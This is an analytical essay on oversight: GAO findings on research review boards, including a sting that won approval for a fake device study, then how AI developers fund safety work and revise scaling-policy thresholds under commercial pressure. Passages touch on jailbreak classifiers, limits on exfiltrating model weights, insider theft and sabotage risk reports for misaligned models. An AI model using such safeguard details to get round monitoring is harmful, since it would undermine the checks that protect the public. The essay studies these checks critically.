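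Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that private investors' interest in profit or speed might make boards less attentive to potential harm. Some also saw benefits, such as better-trained staff. Five of the six commercial boards in GAO's sample kept people who ran the business side off the review board, and some companies limited what board members could learn about company finances. These precautions are sensible, but the companies still depend on repeat business from sponsors.

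Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2023) said that the private equity takeover of review boards had worsened conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight. GAO's evidence doesn't establish this, because it is mainly expert opinion and GAO didn't compare the decisions of boards with different owners. A better test would change who pays the board while keeping the studies the same, as economists have done with pollution auditors.

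### The undercover test

GAO had tested commercial boards more directly a decade earlier. According to BioWorld, a congressional committee requested the test after learning that one board had let an antibiotic study continue without examining reports of fraud. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz 2009), GAO's testimony to Congress, describes how investigators made up a device to help women heal after surgery, a company to make it, and a researcher with a forged medical licence. They sent a study plan for the device to three commercial boards, chosen because they required less burdensome initial paperwork than others.

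One board approved the study by seven votes to none after asking for minor changes, including a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and nobody checked the FDA's public database. The second board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, which didn't exist, and an employee later called the plan "junk". A member of the third board said the study was the riskiest he had seen there. The investigators withdrew from the second and third boards because they couldn't answer their questions.

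The board that approved the study was Coast IRB in Colorado. Its chief executive said that the trial had looked low-risk and that boards had no duty to check applicants' credentials, BioWorld reported. The other two boards hadn't questioned the forged licence either, which supports his point about credentials, but they had noticed that the safety evidence was missing. Coast soon announced it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

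One approval out of three is weak evidence about commercial boards in general. Even if GAO had picked the three at random, the result would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The test also included no university boards, so it can't show that commercial boards are worse.

A single careless board can do a lot of damage, because a sponsor needs only one approval. Suppose each board has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous study, and a sponsor can apply to five without telling any of them about the others. If the boards make their mistakes independently, the sponsor has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.9⁵). In 1998, some commercial boards themselves saw a good case for requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews.

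The investigators also invented a review board with no medical expertise and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The companies may only have wanted prompt service, but HHS's response is harder to excuse. HHS registered the fake board and then accepted it as the reviewer for the fake device company. Officials said they didn't check whether the information was true.

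### Harmless research that has to wait

Many researchers have the opposite complaint, that boards are too cautious. In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag argued that officials had extended rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and surveys without good evidence that such work was harming people. The law professor Carl Schneider went further in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) and argued that the whole system probably does more harm than good, because it slows research that could save lives. On this view, much of what boards do protects the institution from lawsuits and federal penalties and does little for research subjects.

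GAO cites a study of 263 boards in which universities took an average of 44 days to approve research that needed a full board meeting. Two university or hospital boards in GAO's own small sample took about 18 weeks. Boards spend some of this time improving a study's design, which may be worthwhile but doesn't necessarily protect subjects. The academic centres that took 37 days in 1998 had under two minutes for each item in their meetings, so many of their studies were probably waiting for a place on a crowded agenda rather than being reviewed carefully.

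There is some evidence that liability matters too. Around 2009, HHS made clear that it wouldn't hold an institution responsible for rule violations by an outside board. Several of the experts and boards GAO interviewed said that this allowed institutions to use outside boards without fear of liability. An institution can reasonably consider its legal position, but if that affects its choice of reviewer, it could easily affect the review as well. Regulators have also accepted part of the critics' case. Their 2017 revision of the main federal rules, meant partly to reduce paperwork, exempted more kinds of research and ended compulsory annual reviews for certain low-risk studies.

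### Who bears the cost of each mistake

Boards can be too lenient with some studies and too strict with others, because each mistake harms different people. If a board approves a dangerous study, the subjects suffer first, but the institution may also face a lawsuit, a federal investigation and bad publicity. If it blocks a harmless study, the researcher loses time, and future patients may miss out on a treatment and never know which board was responsible.

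Suppose a study would produce knowledge worth $1 million to society but might cause $10 million of harm. It would be worth doing for society if the chance of harm were below 10%. The university would bear half the harm, or $5 million, but get only $10,000 of the benefit. A board that considered only the university's interests would refuse the study unless the chance of harm was below 0.2%. If the study also brought the university $1 million in funding, the same board would accept up to about a 20% chance of harm. The board would therefore block an unfunded study with a 1% risk and approve a funded one with a 15% risk, and both decisions would be wrong for society.

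Real board members aren't this calculating, and many care deeply about research subjects. But if the example is roughly right, university boards should be strictest with low-cost, low-risk projects, such as student interviews, and most lenient with trials that bring in a lot of money. None of the surveys compares how boards treat funded and unfunded studies, so this explanation is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it. A commercial board has less reason to delay harmless work, since delays annoy its customers. Its main reason to refuse a dangerous study is the damage it would suffer, as Coast did, if somebody found out it had approved one.

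A trial of oxygen levels for premature babies, run at 22 American sites from 2004 to 2009, shows the harm that can come from blocking research and from approving it without adequate disclosure. Doctors compared higher and lower levels within the range that guidelines then allowed. Babies who received less oxygen had lower rates of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but significantly more of them died. The American Academy of Pediatrics changed its guidelines as a result, so blocking the trial would have left other babies at risk for longer. But in 2013, HHS found that the consent forms approved by the lead site's board had failed to describe all the reasonably foreseeable risks, including the possible higher risk of death. The board could have required the forms to disclose these risks without stopping the research.

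### What inspectors check and what nobody has measured

Inspectors rarely visit the boards. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, and the HHS office that oversees federally funded research averaged about seven. At that rate, the HHS office would need more than two centuries to visit every organisation it supervises. It had only three or four people working on compliance.

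The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections. The HHS office found at least one violation by the board in about half of its 29 routine inspections. The HHS figure includes less serious violations, but the HHS inspections were also more thorough. An HHS team of eight to ten people examined 30 to 50 studies and attended a board meeting, while the FDA usually looked at no more than three studies.

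The FDA now plans to inspect commercial boards at least every five years, with no fixed schedule for the others. It had calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it can manage. It also found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. In December 2025, according to GAO, the FDA was still writing this plan into its procedures and exploring whether AI tools could help it carry out more inspections. The HHS office was developing a new way to choose which boards to inspect, but said staff cuts would slow that work.

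More inspections would still not show whether the boards make research safer. Inspectors mostly check whether a board followed the rules, and the FDA's most common serious findings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Nobody has measured whether the boards reduce harm to research subjects. In 1998 the inspector general called for evaluations of the boards' performance, and 25 years later GAO found that the government still had no accepted way to do them.

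A low injury rate might have little to do with the board, since sponsors, researchers and the data monitoring committees that follow results during large trials also protect subjects. There is also no obvious comparison group, because most risky research in the United States can't legally begin without a board's approval. Sending the same invented studies to a hundred boards would at least show how much their judgements differ and how many miss an obvious danger. This would be a larger and fairer version of the 2009 test, though it still couldn't measure how many injuries boards prevent.

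Experts suggested mock studies of this kind to GAO, along with audits of board meetings and surveys of research subjects. HHS discussed the options publicly in 2023 and 2024 but adopted none. GAO still closed its recommendation as implemented, because it had asked HHS to consult people about possible measures and to adopt them only "as appropriate".

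## How safety work competes for computing power, staff and launch dates inside AI developers

A university's review board needs little from the university beyond meeting time and a few staff. Safety researchers at an AI developer need much more from their employer. They need the specialised chips that the company also uses to train new models and serve paying customers, engineers from other departments to install the safeguards they design, and enough time to test a model before its launch. Any resources the company gives them are unavailable for its products, at least in the short run.

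Outsiders have three kinds of evidence about how developers divide these resources: company statements, press reports that often rely on anonymous sources, and accounts by current or former employees. Companies are more willing to announce planned spending than to report actual spending, and people who resign in protest rarely say much about the requests their managers granted. All three kinds of evidence exist for OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power.

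### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI publicly promised to devote a fifth of the computing power, or "compute", it had secured by then to this problem over four years. The plan depended on this compute because the team hoped to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then run it on a vast scale.

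OpenAI closed the team the following May. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a press report, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said the team never came close to getting 20%. The team drew on the ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A later New Yorker investigation, as relayed by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

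The pledge was vague enough to argue over. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. It could have read the pledge as 20,000 chips for all four years, 5,000 a year, or 1,000 a year for three years and 17,000 in the fourth. The first plan provides four times as much computing as either of the others. Under the third plan, the team would have been on schedule with 1% of the chips in its first year.

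OpenAI had pledged the computing power to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that other teams' work counted toward the pledge. It could also have argued that it still had three years to keep its promise. It didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

OpenAI had tied its pledge to its computing power as of July 2023, so even if fully honoured, the pledge would have shrunk as a share of the company's computing power as that grew. If the total had tripled every year, the promised amount would have fallen from 20% of it to about 7% after one year and less than 1% after three.

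With quarterly budgets, the team would have had to win the same argument 16 times in four years. Each time, executives would have seen which product or training run needed the chips, while the benefits of controlling a superintelligent system were years away. As Milgrom and Roberts pointed out, an executive can't credibly promise to ignore later requests, so announcing the 20% did not stop other teams from asking for the same chips.

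The team's access to computing power may also have depended on its leader's standing. Sutskever had voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after that dispute, and sources also told him that only Sutskever had enough political capital to win the team its share. Another source said the shortage had existed since the team's first days. If so, the simpler explanation is that executives never ranked the work as highly as their announcement suggested.

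Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements then allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it, though Altman said it had never done so and he hadn't known about the clause. The sources had little reason to invent a story when they had so much to lose. But they worked on or near one team, and they may not have known how badly other teams needed the chips.

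Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. A company can legitimately move resources away from a research plan it no longer believes in, but that change of view would have been a reason to revise the pledge publicly. The refusals Kahn describes also began well before Altman and Brockman gave this explanation.

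### OpenAI's changing safety teams

OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. More safety researchers resigned that summer, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Fortune (2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, thought resignations had decimated the group working on the dangers of human-level AI. A shrinking team doesn't prove that the company cut its funding, because there may have been money for jobs that people no longer wanted. But if researchers leave because they can't get chips, a shortage of computing power also causes a shortage of staff.

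OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to work in the non-profit sector, where he expected more freedom to publish. It later closed its Mission Alignment team. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

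The latest dispute is over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. The Financial Times reported in August that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted that publishing its original story without asking OpenAI for comment was a mistake, but the Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report.

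Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, now studies the implications of self-improving AI systems.

OpenAI and the newspaper agree that several specialists now lead work that used to belong to one team, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. For resources, it matters more who sets the specialists' priorities and who can reassign their staff when a launch is late. If Jain decides both, OpenAI may have changed little besides the organisation chart. If the heads of the product or research teams decide, the specialists have to bargain with the people whose models they assess. OpenAI named the specialists' manager in its statement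 but didn't explain who makes these decisions, and it gave no staff numbers from before or after the change.

OpenAI was also trying to become leaner before going public. The Next Web reports that Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT, and that the company shut down its video app, Sora. There is no evidence that by "side quests" he meant safety work. But a safety team asking for more staff that summer was doing so while the company was closing whole products to save effort.

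### Twelve launches and a resignation

A launch date can shorten safety work even when nobody cuts its budget. Suppose a company plans four weeks of final testing, and training ends three weeks late. If the launch date doesn't move, the testers lose those three weeks because their work comes last. They can start earlier on unfinished versions of the model, but then they have to judge whether the results still apply to the finished one.

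David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team over the company's pace and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If he wrote them throughout that time, he averaged one every three and a half months.

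In parts of his essay quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), David Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but said the company was rushing from one launch to the next without taking enough care. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that its models had become too capable for that approach. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

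OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are substantial, and most require money and staff time, but they don't address the complaint that people had too little time for each launch.

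That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. So a safety finding can delay a launch, even late in the process. Robinson could still be right, because a company that halts a launch over a clear failure may still leave too little time to look for less obvious problems. Data on the number of testing days before each launch would help settle this, especially if they showed how testing time changed when training ran late.

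### Researchers who are hard to replace

Elite AI researchers have some bargaining power because so few people can do their jobs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition between companies has driven the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep such researchers.

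Curi reports that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company said it based its positions on what it saw in its own technology.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, headquarters directs investment to managers who might otherwise leave. The same mechanism could help safety work at an AI developer if the people the company most fears losing care about safety. But Curi's examples concern politics, where executives can concede without giving up any chips. Giving a researcher a fifth of the company's computing power would be much more expensive.

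This bargaining power has limits. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information and breaking the trust needed to keep its systems safe. The dismissed researchers said that safety staff would be afraid to raise concerns. The company responded to this claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Companies need to protect their secrets, and outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three did, but even a justified dismissal may make the remaining staff more careful about what they say.

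Resigning also uses up a researcher's leverage. Leike and Robinson drew public attention to their complaints by leaving, but they could no longer argue for resources in budget meetings.

### How Anthropic's policy claims other teams' time

Anthropic's safety staff have used the company's scaling policy to get help from people who don't work for them. The best example is the company's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied protections called ASL-3 to its strongest models, mainly to stop novices from using them to make chemical or biological weapons. The protections include classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations for dangerous content.

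In February 2026, the employee who led the rewrite of the policy described in a personal account how much work this took. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and adjust those systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, and decided who should get an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections.

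The people involved had different managers and priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. Without a shared goal, some would have done their part and others wouldn't have, and the weakest part would have let jailbreaks through. The policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a public goal to point to, with the leadership's support. The officer met regularly with people from many departments and took part in decisions that could weaken the protections.

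The employee thinks that Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without something like the policy, and that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it. He is much less certain that the result was worth the effort. His doubts are more persuasive than his praise because he had promoted scaling policies since 2023 and had a stake in their success.

Publishing the details also helped. Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed its protections met the ASL-3 standard. When staff later proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Staff could still make the change, but they needed a reason they were willing to publish.

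The effect on security was more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to concentrate on protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company focused especially on limiting how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and an intruder can send out only 1 megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying the weights would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.

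The employee considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. When a policy names one kind of protection, people who favor that protection have an advantage in every argument over staff. This is what the drafters wanted if they chose well, but if they chose badly, the security team may have trouble getting permission to work on something it knows would be more useful. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard covered theft by Anthropic's own technical experts.

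The next level of protection was too ambitious to push teams into meeting it. Staff understood the old policy to require defences against state-backed attackers once models became capable enough, which the company expected could happen within two years. The employee saw no way to build such defences in time without slowing or pausing development, possibly for years. Teams could try long shots, or keep making ordinary improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. This also put pressure on the company's findings about its models' capabilities. He concluded that a public goal works best when it is difficult but people believe they can reach it.

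### The Roadmap's goals

Anthropic designed its Frontier Safety Roadmap to get other departments to help with safety work even when it conflicts with commercial priorities. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so an engineer who gets a request from the safety team can check whether it serves one of the company's stated goals.

Missing a goal doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay a model. The employee who led the rewrite expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to provide enough pressure. By 19 October 2026, according to Anthropic, the main goals stood as follows:

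| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Improve security in many areas at once | 1 July 2027 | Open, with data-centre and platform security added |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Propose how governments can support embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New |
| Publish policy options on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | New |
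| Complete the first phase of ambitious security research | 30 September 2026, moved from 15 May | "Broadly achieved" |
| Automate attacks on its own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met early |
| Ensure that training and testing follow Claude's constitution | None current | Retired |

Anthropic delayed the ambitious security research by four and a half months so that the same people could work on the broader security improvements. This looks like a sensible correction of the imbalance the employee had described. Under a rigid commitment, the company might have had to finish the less useful project first. But because the decision moved resources from one safety goal to another, it doesn't show whether the Roadmap can lead the company to take resources from a product team, which is harder.

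When Anthropic reported on the research in October, it said it had built a prototype of a highly secure working environment but had not focused on physical security to match, "in favor of other work". It didn't say what the other work was. The second project, which checks that a model's outputs come from the intended weights, produced a working prototype.

Early success in automating attacks may free some staff for other work. One comparison tested an automated system against human bug bounty entries on eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, 24 combinations in all. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounty programme took weeks or months. The comparison covered only one kind of danger, but if the method works for others, the safety team will need to bargain for fewer people.

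The retired goal is more worrying. It covered several checks on whether Claude's training and behaviour followed its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act. The company did much of this work but published less testing of its alignment arguments than it had planned. It also stopped routinely reviewing samples of its training data because the reviews found nothing that other checks had missed.

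Dropping an unproductive check can be a sensible way to save staff time, but a clean sample is weak evidence that rare faults are absent. If one training item in 1,000 were faulty and reviewers looked at 500, they would find no fault about 61% of the time. Anthropic's existing reviews may well catch such faults, and the company sampled once more with the same result.

The change left the Roadmap without a dated goal for alignment, one of the four areas in which Anthropic says it must improve quickly and dramatically. Six weeks later, Amodei announced that more than 100 technical staff were moving to projects that included alignment. The company can evidently find people for this work without a Roadmap goal. The goals are also a poor guide to where staff work, because the Roadmap lists no budget, headcount or computing power for any of them.

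### What a comparison between companies would need

The available figures measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully compared. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people and perhaps 1% to 2% of the company's computing power at some point before May 2024. Anthropic's figure of more than 100 counts people who moved in late 2026, but doesn't show how many already worked on safety. Neither figure gives the share of a company's resources that goes to safety.

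Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would first require a common definition of safety staff. Suppose a developer has 2,000 technical employees. Sixty study catastrophic risks, 240 train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and 100 work on security. The company could truthfully say that 3%, 15% or 20% of its technical staff work on safety, depending on which groups it counts. The training group is the easiest to fund because customers also want models that follow instructions, so a company under commercial pressure might keep its overall percentage steady while the catastrophic risk group shrinks from 60 people to 20.

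Spending has the same problem, and computing power adds another. An old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, so a company should report the type of chip as well as the hours. Testing time is easier to define, as the number of days between testers receiving a version of the model and the model's launch. But a company could increase that number by handing over an unfinished version early.

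### Whether to spread safety staff across product teams

OpenAI's reorganisations raise the question of whether safety staff should have their own team. The Information reported in 2024 that several AI safety experts thought it might have been a mistake from the start to separate the Superalignment team from other researchers, partly because this encouraged an us-versus-them attitude. A separate team may learn about a design too late to change it, and other teams can treat its warnings as somebody else's responsibility. The Next Web adds that people can end up filing warnings with a central team without acting on them.

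Anthropic's experience with jailbreaks supports part of this argument. Researchers could design a classifier on their own, but it protected nobody until production engineers had installed it and customer teams had agreed on the exemptions. Safety specialists who already worked alongside those engineers would have gotten cooperation more easily.

The opposing argument is that specialists who work for a product team also depend on it. Suppose a company has 30 safety staff in a central team, and six product leaders each want to borrow two of them for a month before a big launch. The central team's leader can see that this would remove 12 people, or 40% of the staff, and can refuse. If the 30 specialists instead work in the six product teams, five in each, every product leader can separately move two of them to launch work. Safety work could then fall by 40% without anyone deciding on a cut of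 that size, or perhaps even noticing it.

Dispersal also makes it harder to see risks that cross subjects. A biology specialist might accept a model because its cyber defences look strong, while the cyber specialist assumes that nobody would attack a model that knows so little dangerous biology. Somebody with the authority to object has to read both assessments. OpenAI says that its specialists all report to the head of safety, which should help if she has the time and power to do this. OpenAI decided to slow the development of Astra in August, just after the reorganisation, so the new arrangement didn't prevent a costly safety decision, although the company hasn't said who made it.

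A company can place specialists in product teams and still keep a central group with its own staff, as banks do with their lines of defence. Having both groups isn't enough, as Credit Suisse's losses on Archegos showed. Specialists in product teams can help design safeguards early and get them installed. The central group should control their pay and decide when they can be reassigned. Otherwise, a product leader whose launch is late will find it easiest to borrow them when the company most needs them to keep testing.

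## How pressure reaches the findings and the rules of AI developers

The employee who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy felt that the company was under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because under the old policy crossing one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long pause. He felt the same pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

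He had argued for the rewrite for a year, and this pressure was one of his main reasons, so he had some motive to stress it. He had also advised on how to apply the old policy, which gave him a motive to defend the findings made under it. Still, people inside a company seldom admit to such pressure in public, and his account matches what the economic models would predict.

Pressure can affect a finding without anyone lying, by changing how sure people want to be before they declare that a threshold has been crossed. Suppose a company would lose $9 billion by declaring a crossing that hadn't happened, and $1 billion by missing a real one. If it counts only the cost of mistakes, it should declare a crossing only when it is more than 90% sure, since 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. If a false alarm would instead cost only $250 million in extra safeguards, the figure falls to 20%. A team that put the chance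 of a crossing at 50% would therefore declare one in the second case but not in the first.

Anthropic's decisions roughly fit this pattern. In May 2025 it turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had acted without proof, and accepted a good deal of work and some annoyed customers as a result. But it had the protections ready and could keep selling its models, so the decision doesn't show what it would have done if it had needed to pause instead.

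A harder case was the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to describe the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the determination. It was therefore already doing much of the work that a crossing would have required, without declaring one, when it removed the threshold two weeks later.

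### Seven changes at Anthropic

Anthropic records its reasons for each revision in a changelog, so its rule changes are easier to trace than most. The table lists only changes that loosened or narrowed a requirement, alongside what the company was doing at the time. The changes come from the changelogs in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and the July 2026 version.

| Date | Change | Stated reason | What was pending |
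|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval made teams test often at the expense of testing well | The latest round had finished three days late |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more tests, and no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | The abilities first described didn't warrant those safeguards | Anthropic had just replaced the autonomy tests specified in the old policy |
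| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels | ASL-3 protections were two months away |
| 14 May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | The relevant threats depended little on employees stealing a model | ASL-3 protections began later that month |
| 24 February 2026 | No commitment to pause, and one threshold for automated AI research instead of two | A lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace | Anthropic was struggling to rule out the lower research threshold |
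| 26 May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons | To track the threat better | The safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 came out two days later |
| 8 July 2026 | The research threshold excludes AI help that only offsets a slowdown | The threshold was meant to catch runaway acceleration | The next Risk Report would cover the company up to 15 July |

A model release was pending at each revision, but that timing alone is weak evidence of pressure because the company releases models so often. If a developer releases a major model every two months, a revision on a random date has about a 50% chance of falling in the month before a release.

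Anthropic also tightened its rules over the same period. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for helping state weapons programmes in March 2025. In February 2026 it brought some internal models into its scheduled risk assessments, and in April it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These additions were mostly procedures, or thresholds that models were still far from reaching. The rules it loosened more often concerned something it would soon have to do. This pattern would fit a company avoiding its obligations, but it could also arise because people learn most about a rule's defects when they first try to follow it.

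The change of May 2025 shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The old security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic explained that an unguarded model would do most harm by reaching large numbers of people, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. This argument about the threat is reasonable, but the employee who led the later rewrite gives a different reason for not covering technical experts with authorised access. He says Anthropic couldn't have stopped them in the time it had. Both reasons can be true, but if the threat from insiders had been greater, only his would still have applied, and the company would have had to choose between delay and a rule it couldn't meet.

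In July 2026, Anthropic settled that the pace of AI progress counts as doubled only if it reaches about twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI tools mattered. If that earlier pace was 100 units a year, the total would have to reach about 200. Suppose the work has since become harder, so researchers without AI would now manage only 50, but AI help brings the total back to 100. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wouldn't count this as a doubling, because nothing suggests that progress is about to accelerate out of control.

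Anthropic narrowed the wording of the threshold just before a Risk Report, which looks bad. But by November it had told investors that it had met the threshold anyway, based on what it expected from coming models. If Anthropic changed the wording to avoid that finding, it delayed the finding by only four months.

### Significant help or a substitute for experts

The new biological threshold may have changed a verdict. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. It now covers models that can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. There may be only a few hundred such experts in the world.

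In the February Risk Report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet give well-resourced groups any uplift in making novel weapons. By August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company said that its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but did not meet a new threshold. The old threshold had been roughly that of significant uplift. Anthropic has since placed Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 below the new threshold too.

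Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 presented the change to the CB-2 threshold as a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reproduces the passage, in which the company argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. Even if that is right, it shows only that the new threshold is no easier to reach. Critics were worried about a model that would have crossed the old threshold but doesn't cross the new one.

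One critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold strictly harder to pass and noted that the policy itself describes the change as a revision. "Strictly" is slightly overstated, because a model could now cross the threshold by enabling a less extreme weapon. The February text required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the current text counts weapons with comparable consequences. But the new wording is clearly more demanding about the kind of help a model must give.

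Under the 2026 policy, a crossing would have meant extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and advising policymakers on the most likely threats. That is much less burdensome than a pause, so Anthropic had less to gain by avoiding the finding. In a commentary on the August Risk Report, Mowshowitz describes the company as moving the goalposts for one of its strongest models, Mythos 5, while also imposing draconian filters on anything biological. As with the research threshold, Anthropic seems to have done much of what a crossing would have required without finding that one had occurred.

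Mowshowitz expects all the leading developers to do more of this. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, they will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, they will treat it as if it had crossed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But the protection then depends on the judgement of people in a hurry to launch, which the thresholds were supposed to replace.

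### Clauses about rivals at three companies

All three developers have left themselves some room to loosen their restrictions if their rivals are careless. Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic broadened its exception. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended this to any rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and few readers seem to have noticed it.

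In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and left it to its usage rules. It published the revision the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. But it had been rating its models' persuasive ability as medium, one level below the rating that would have blocked a release, so the persuasion rule wasn't clearly about to block one. OpenAI announced its August 2026 rewrite closer to an expected threshold crossing, though it still declared that crossing two weeks later.

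Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It revised the framework that September, soon after its tests had given early warnings that Gemini models were approaching thresholds for cyberattacks and for weapons. The main changes added requirements, including safety reviews before some large internal deployments and a threshold for harmful manipulation. A developer can evidently tighten its rules as its models approach the thresholds.

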